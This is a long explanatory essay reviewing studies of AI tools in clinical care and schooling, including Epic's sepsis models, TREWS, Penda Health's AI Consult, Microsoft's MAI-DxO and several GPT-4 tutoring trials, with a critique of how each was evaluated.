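Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in hospitals. A reliable early warning would be valuable because quick treatment with antibiotics saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that calculated a sepsis score every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

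Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the cut-off their hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis. It found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

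Sepsis was about eleven times as common in these hospital stays as cancer is in the screening example, so a larger share of the alerts should have been correct. A sepsis model as accurate as the Swedish screening programme would have been right in nearly four out of five alerts. Epic's model did much worse because its specificity was only 83%.

Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low cut-off and that hospitals are supposed to tune the model first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing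 gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's own documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 at Michigan.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what sepsis is. Epic had defined it by billing codes. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a University of Michigan researcher who said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not useful to patients. Doctors enter billing codes after the fact, and patients whose sepsis nobody recognised may never get a sepsis code. Whether a patient has sepsis is less clear-cut than whether two photos show the same person, so the developers of a sepsis model have to choose a definition.

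The model's inputs also included whether the patient had been given antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Its score could therefore rise because the doctors it was meant to warn had already noticed the problem. In a later study, Michigan researchers removed this advantage by using only scores from before any test or treatment, and the model then did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the figures as 87% over the whole stay and 53% before doctors ordered a blood culture.

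*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the model at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. So Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals where it measured them, but they were of little use to a hospital that hadn't tested the model on its own patients. Doctors couldn't make up for the lack of testing by watching the alerts, because they had no way to count the cases that never produced one.

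### The second version

Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, so a hospital could adjust little besides the cut-off. The new version is a different type of model that each hospital can train on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

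Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. It did better than the old model at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. It also depended less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or related tests.

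Results still differed widely between hospitals, even though each had trained the model on its own data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's cut-off. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at a hospital in Oregon.

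Most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts about the same patient, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the rest more accurate. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

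Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the new model for almost six months without showing the scores to anyone. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the same 198,494 visits included between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. With the definition the hospital group had used to train the model, a cut-off that caught 82% of cases was correct for about 11% of the visits it flagged. The model also worked better in the emergency department than in intensive care, where patients are sicker and sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems.

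Running the model silently is a good way to test it, because the hospital learns the error rate before any alert can affect a patient. But this requires data specialists and months of work for a single tool, and the hospital must first decide what counts as sepsis. Neither study measured whether fewer patients died.

### TREWS and the response to alerts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed another sepsis system, TREWS, with the nurses and doctors who would use it. At the clinicians' request, the version described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* raised an alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared. It also accounted for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. Clinicians recorded their assessment on a page in the patient's record, so the hospital could see what happened to each alert.

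| | Epic's first model at Michigan | Epic's second model at four health systems | TREWS at five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits or stays | 38,455 | 227,091 | 469,419 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60%, set by the researchers | 82% |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% | 38% of the alerts that clinicians assessed |
| Visits or stays with an alert | 18% | About 5% to 19% | About 7% |

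The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and covered different patients. The TREWS figure of 38% also relies on the judgement of clinicians who had seen the alert. These problems don't explain the difference in how staff responded as easily. Staff assessed 89% of TREWS alerts, and 73% within three hours, while at one health system that used Epic's model, they acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. When most alerts are wrong, staff learn to ignore them, including the correct ones.

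In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded the company that sells the system.

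The study compares patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts were confirmed late or never. Every patient had an alert, so it doesn't compare TREWS with ordinary care. Some accounts call it a trial, but nobody was assigned to a fast or slow response, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. If clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, 13.3% of the patients with a quick confirmation will die, compared with 17.5% of the others, even if the alert has no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could find in the records, but records don't include everything a doctor sees, or how busy the ward was that night.

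In 2022 Tarabichi and colleagues reported a small randomised trial of Epic's first sepsis model, covering about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland whom the model had flagged. For half of them, the hospital showed the warning to the emergency staff and also notified a pharmacist. These patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. So a model that failed at Michigan was useful at another hospital that had assigned someone to act on its warnings. The trial was at one hospital, though, and can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist.

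Sepsis alerts in general may help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used them. This is an association across many kinds of alert, so it doesn't show whether a particular product will work in a given hospital.

### When the radiologist trusts a wrong score

Hospitals rely on a person to catch the mistakes of both breast-screening software and sepsis alerts. The main evidence that this check can fail comes from the mammogram experiments described earlier, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The experiments' designs limit how far their results apply to a real clinic.

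In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 24.8% when it was wrong, a drop almost as large as among beginners. Neither figure comes from scans they read alone, so the drop combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient depended on the answers.

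The other experiment did compare readings with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, including radiologists, examined 60 sets of mammograms both ways while a camera tracked their eyes. When the software failed to mark a cancer, they did worse with it than without it. The group was small and the researchers deliberately included many such failures, but the result still matters for the Swedish method, in which only one person looks at a scan with a low score.

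The German study has some evidence from real screening on whether "normal" tags make radiologists less careful. Radiologists who could see the tags found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 13 per 100,000. Where neither radiologist used the software, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had also classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The lower rate is what one would expect if the tags made radiologists less careful. But the cancer counts are tiny, radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, and they referred about 5% of these scans in both groups for discussion with colleagues. They also rejected more than half of the safety-net alerts they saw, so they were not simply doing what the software suggested.

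For a hospital deciding whether to use such software, the Swedish trial is a better guide than the experiments. It measured radiologists and software together, with the software's real error rate, and interval cancers did not rise noticeably. Wrong scores probably misled some radiologists in the trial too, but the cancers found with the software's help outweighed those errors. The experiments are more useful for deciding how to show the score. Vara's safety net, for instance, has radiologists give an opinion first, so a wrong alert is less likely to sway them.

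People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Two radiologists who read a scan without seeing each other's opinion avoid this problem, but the Swedish method removes that protection for most scans.

### Colonoscopy without the software

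People can check software only while they can still do the job without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence that doctors might lose this ability. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The software draws a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. It helps while it is on. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, although most of the extra growths were small.

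Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI polyp-detection software at four centres in Poland that had introduced it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

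Loss of skill is one explanation. A doctor used to waiting for a box may search the screen less actively when no box can appear. But the researchers did not assign anyone at random, and three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The patients may have been different in the second period, or the doctors more rushed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies then, including those with AI, almost twice as many as in the first period.

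Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. In randomised trials, such software raised the rate considerably, so something else had probably changed at these centres, such as the mix of patients or the time available for each one. That could explain some or all of the fall in the unassisted procedures.

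The finding is still worth following up, because hospitals sometimes have to work without their software and doctors who train with it from the start may never learn to search unaided. A hospital could check the finding by switching the software off for a random tenth of colonoscopies and tracking the detection rate over several years. These patients would lose the software's help, so the share would have to be small and they would have to consent.

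## General models in diagnosis: open chat and structured use

Polyp detectors and sepsis scores each perform one task, but working out what is wrong with a patient can involve any organ and any kind of evidence. Developers of broader diagnostic tools have therefore turned to general-purpose models. They can offer such a model as an open chat window, or build a product that controls what information the model receives, when it responds and in what form. Studies from Britain, Kenya and the United States have tested very different products of this second kind.

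### Open chat with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to judge medical scenarios as if they were the patient. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

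The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Newer models have since replaced all three.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, or no more than about 48% of cases.

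In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. People using a model were at least 60 percentage points less accurate than the model alone. About 26 of those points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and the other 34 or more because the person left it out of the final answer.

Models often missed the condition because people didn't tell them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one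 to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

When a model mentioned the right condition, people had trouble recognising it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A doctor would normally do both of these jobs. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, points out that health professionals spend much of their training learning to diagnose from disorganised and incomplete information. In an open chat, the patient has to do much of that work.

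Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the models lost a good deal of accuracy in conversation even when no human took part. But simulated patients and real people did well on different scenarios. Exam questions were no better a guide to how real people would do. In several cases a model scored over 80% on licensing questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

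The participants weren't ill, and a person with a real headache may describe it better or be too frightened to think clearly. A newer model might also ask better questions. The study is strong evidence that these chatbots didn't help the public with these scenarios, but it tested only open chat, so it can't show whether a fixed interview or a form built on the same models would have worked better.

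### A check on the clinician's notes

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built GPT-4o into its patient records software as a tool called AI Consult, which has no chat window. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice and treats almost every kind of illness.

Penda had started with a much narrower tool. In 2019 and 2020 it added fixed decision trees for some common conditions, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Within a year, these and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the decision trees didn't cover most of the cases clinicians saw. In February 2024 Penda introduced a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians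 used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The version from January 2025 runs automatically. Suppose a mother brings in a child with a cough. When the clinical officer types the complaint and some notes and moves to the next box, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves each level of warning. The officer hasn't recorded the child's temperature or breathing rate, so a red warning appears, which the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer takes the measurements and enters a common cold as the diagnosis, and a green tick appears. If the officer then prescribes an antibiotic, another red warning appears, with the reason the child doesn't need one. The officer can keep the prescription or delete it. After a deletion, the model checks the notes again and the warning clears.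 Less serious concerns appear as a yellow bell, which the officer can ignore.

The warnings can matter greatly in a single case. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect.

Small design choices determined whether clinicians could use the advice. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red warnings about gaps in the medical history that a busy clinic could not fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those warnings. It also prioritized quick replies over the better reasoning of slower models. The loss in reasoning quality may be considerable, since OpenAI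 reports that its later reasoning model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test.

### Fewer errors, after a slow start

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the tool existed, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

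Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, so most errors remained. The reductions equal one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that without the tool, about 35% of visits involved a diagnostic error and about 55% a treatment error, at least by the raters' standards.

In the first month, the tool barely changed what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. It could calculate the same figure for clinicians without the tool, because the software also checked their notes but hid the results. The two groups differed only slightly, although Penda's reviewers thought the warnings were generally sound.

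Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. It also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient left to write them during the visit, since a warning is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine. Unresolved warnings fell substantially, and the gap in errors between the two groups grew. Clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them, and the share of visits that triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

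OpenAI paid for the study and selected the physicians who rated the notes, and its employees co-wrote the paper. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the scores. A more basic weakness is that the raters saw only the notes, because a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

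### What happened to the patients

A second trial ran from April to July 2025 and followed the patients themselves. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI.

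The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw rates don't account for the different mix of clinics in each group. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the rest. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues found 23% lower odds of treatment failure with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

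The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure, with or without the tool, so even preventing a quarter of failures would help only about five patients in 1,000. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, and simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them.

The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including the correct use of antibiotics and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients with fever, so it could easily have missed a small effect, but the blood pressure comparison covered about 5,600 adults.

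The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Unlike the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiments, Penda's clinicians mostly erred by ignoring good ones. One reason may be that the trial added no incentives to use the tool, though Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback that left less room for improvement.

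### Microsoft's panel of five roles

AI Consult reviews decisions that a clinician has already made, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO itself chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. Its developers published their results in *Science* in October 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), described the method.

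"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The player, a doctor or an AI system, can ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, this model makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the software adds up the price of the tests.

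MAI-DxO has one general-purpose model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and a fifth checks that the test orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After the roles debate, the system asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

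Bayes' rule explains why the choice of test matters. The new probability of each disease is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of that test result in patients with the disease. Suppose diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a test is positive in 80% of patients with B but only 20% of those with A or C. After a positive result, the products are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.02, so B rises to 63% and A falls to 32%. A test that is positive equally often in all three diseases would leave the probabilities unchanged.

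字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient who kept falling, had weak legs, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. With the five roles, the system connected the patient's bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

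MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These gaps are large, but they are weak evidence about the value of the five roles, because the physicians differed from the system in knowledge as well as method. The physicians were also generalists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that a real hospital would usually pass cases like the journal's to specialists or a team, and the study included neither. The journal set also has no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

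### The same model with and without the panel

The 2025 version of the study included a better test of structure, in which Nori and colleagues ran the same models with the panel and with only a short, plain prompt.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
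| o3 with the panel and a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel raised the accuracy of o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the test, by 3.3 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. Its clearer benefit was a 40% cut in costs. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 under the same plain prompt raised accuracy by 29 points. Across models from several companies, the panel added 11 points on average and helped weaker models most. Combining several panels significantly improved o3's accuracy but eliminated most of the cost saving.

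The results in *Science* follow the same pattern. IT之家 reports that stronger underlying models accounted for much of the improvement and that the panel added to it, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. A separate *Science* study from April 2026 also suggests that the model's strength matters. An OpenAI reasoning model often outperformed both doctors and the older GPT-4, including on real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

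The plain prompt was already more structured than open chat. It instructed the model to ask questions, order tests and then commit to one diagnosis, and every question got an accurate answer in clinical language from the case file. So the comparison measures what five roles add to an already structured exchange. Structure might add much more when a worried person types half of their symptoms into a chat window.

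### User, structure or model

The British, Kenyan and American results could differ because of who used the model, how the product organised the exchange, or how capable the model was. Most available comparisons change more than one of these at once.

| Comparison | User | Structure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford study: model given the full scenario, or people chatting with it | Differs | Differs | Same |
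| GPT-4o in the Oxford study, or GPT-4o in AI Consult | Differs | Differs | Nearly the same |
| Penda clinicians with AI Consult, or without it | Same | Differs | One group had no model |
| MAI-DxO, or physicians | Differs | Differs | One group had no model |
| o3 with the panel, or with a plain prompt | None | Differs | Same |
| o3, or GPT-4o, with a plain prompt | None | Same | Differs |

GPT-4o helped clinicians in Nairobi but not the public in Britain. Structure may explain some of this difference, but the clinicians had also examined the patient, knew which symptoms to record and could judge the advice. Only the tests that compared one model with and without Microsoft's panel isolate the effect of structure, and they involved no human user.

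Medical expertise doesn't guarantee good results with open chat. In the NOHARM research, physicians with a GPT-5.4 chat window wrote better plans than those without AI but still left out many of the model's good recommendations. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than those without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Penda's clinicians also ignored good advice, even though the product showed it to them at the right moment. Training and coaching then reduced the number of unresolved warnings, while the users and the model stayed the same.

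Penda could learn more about the effect of the interface by giving some clinicians AI Consult and others the same model in a chat window, with equal training for both. Researchers have run this kind of experiment with tutoring software. Penda's switch from a button to automatic checks offers a similar comparison, but Penda also changed the warnings and the training at about the same time.

Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study MAI-DxO with real patients. In the published tests, a language model simulated the patient, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were poor predictors of how real people fare. A system that chooses its own questions might elicit the symptoms that people in the Oxford study didn't mention. To show that the five roles were responsible for any improvement, the Boston researchers would also have to let some patients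 talk to the same model without those roles.

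## Tutoring software compared with an open chatbot

Education researchers have already run the kind of experiment that Penda's clinics could run, comparing two products built on the same model. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some school students an open GPT-4 chat and others a GPT-4 tutor that offered hints and withheld answers. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, tests the effect of narrowing the product, since the model was general in both cases and could only reply.

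### Practice and exams in a Turkish school

In autumn 2023, the researchers worked with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school. They assigned about 50 whole classes to the open chat, the restricted tutor, or course books and notes alone. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems with whatever help their group allowed, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

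The working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both prompts for a problem about finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The open chat's prompt contained the problem and instructions for GPT-4 to tutor the student and do what the student asked. The restricted tutor's prompt also contained the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it. Its instructions were for GPT-4 to ask what the student had tried, give as little help as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. Teachers had added likely student mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3, and advice on how to respond to them.

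| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open GPT-4 chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Restricted GPT-4 tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the product it used. Students with the open chat did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the restricted tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The restriction removed most of the harm but did not clearly raise exam scores. Allowing for chance, the tutor could have lowered exam scores by up to about three points or raised them by up to about two.

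Students misjudged these effects. Those with the open chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the restricted tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Students who can't tell that a tool is hurting their learning have little reason to stop using it. These students were failing to learn a skill, unlike the Polish colonoscopists, who may have lost one they already had.

### Hints or supplied solutions

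The restricted tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from. The solutions mattered because GPT-4 was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chat each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. It made logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

To find out whether these errors misled students, the researchers compared problems the chat often got wrong with problems it usually got right. The errors clearly lowered practice scores. The estimates imply that an open chat that made no mistakes would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, about as much as the restricted tutor did. The tutor's lead in practice scores therefore probably came mostly from the solutions it was given.

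The chat's errors explain less of the difference in the exam. At the chat's average error rates, the estimated loss is 0.035 + 0.42 × 0.029 + 0.08 × 0.099, or about 5.5 percentage points, and 3.5 of those points would remain even if the chat were always right. Each part of this estimate could be due to chance, so the calculation is weak evidence on its own, but the transcripts support it. The most common message to the open chat was "What is the answer?" In all but a small share of conversations, the student at some point asked for the answer or simply repeated the question. Students with the restricted tutor more often attempted the problem or asked for help with it.

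Withholding answers is therefore the likelier reason that exam scores held up. A proper test would need two more groups: one with a chatbot that had the solutions and could reveal them, and one with a tutor that gave hints without having the solutions. Newer models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so supplying solutions should matter less than it did in 2023, but students can copy answers from an accurate chatbot just as easily.

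### A human tutor in charge

An AI tutoring tool can also be limited to making suggestions. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a Stanford University tool that only human tutors see. A tutor who isn't sure how to respond to a child's mistake can click a button. The software sends GPT-4 the lesson topic and up to ten recent messages, with names removed, and shows three possible replies based on different teaching strategies. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for others or ignore them all.

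The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024, with 783 online tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 from a school district in the southern United States. A randomly chosen half of the tutors got the tool. Students passed the short quiz for a lesson in 66% of sessions with these tutors, compared with 62% of sessions with the others. The difference was largest for the lowest-rated tutors, whose students passed in 65% of sessions with the tool and 56% without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

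The quizzes test what a student has just practised. Wang and colleagues had planned to use end-of-year mathematics tests as their main outcome, and found no significant gain on those. However, students moved between tutors with and without the tool, so the trial had little chance of detecting a gain. Having the tool available raised the pass rate by 4 points, while using it raised the rate by an estimated 14, which implies that tutors used it in fewer than a third of sessions. The records don't distinguish a first request from a change of strategy, so they can't show how often tutors rejected the initial suggestions. One of the researchers worked part-time with FEV Tutor, the company that employed the tutors, to build the tool into its platform.

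The AI had a larger role in a 2025 trial on Eedi, a mathematics platform used in British schools (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). LearnLM, a Google model specialised in teaching, drafted messages to students, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it. The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools, and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM.

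| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint for correcting the immediate mistake. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next unit could be due to chance (95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 higher).

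Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and another 2% after changing only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. About 44% of their changes adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept generating questions after a student had understood or lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone.

The researchers counted five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But their review covered only the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor overlooked and sent. The high approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that tutors checked them lightly. No students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' changes contributed.

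Google and Eedi employees ran the study, and Eedi's research funders include the Rockefeller and Walton Family foundations. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini, its general-purpose model, so a school no longer needs the specialised model to get them.

### Students who learned from ordinary ChatGPT

Open chat doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about 70% of that group did, almost always through ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group without access scored 56.3% and the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, which could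 be due to chance.

Cheating may account for some of the gain on the first test. Students with AI access more often admitted breaking the rules, and leaving out everyone who admitted it nearly halved the estimated effect. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later.

The effect also seemed to depend on how students used the chat. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work, and most of the rest did both. The students who had it do the work submitted much better essays on the day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of the group without access. Students chose their own approach, so other differences between them may partly explain these results.

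Different tasks may explain why these results differ from the Turkish ones. In Turkey, students were supposed to learn by solving the practice problems, so anyone who copied the answers missed that practice. The undergraduates had to understand a new subject, which ChatGPT could explain to them.

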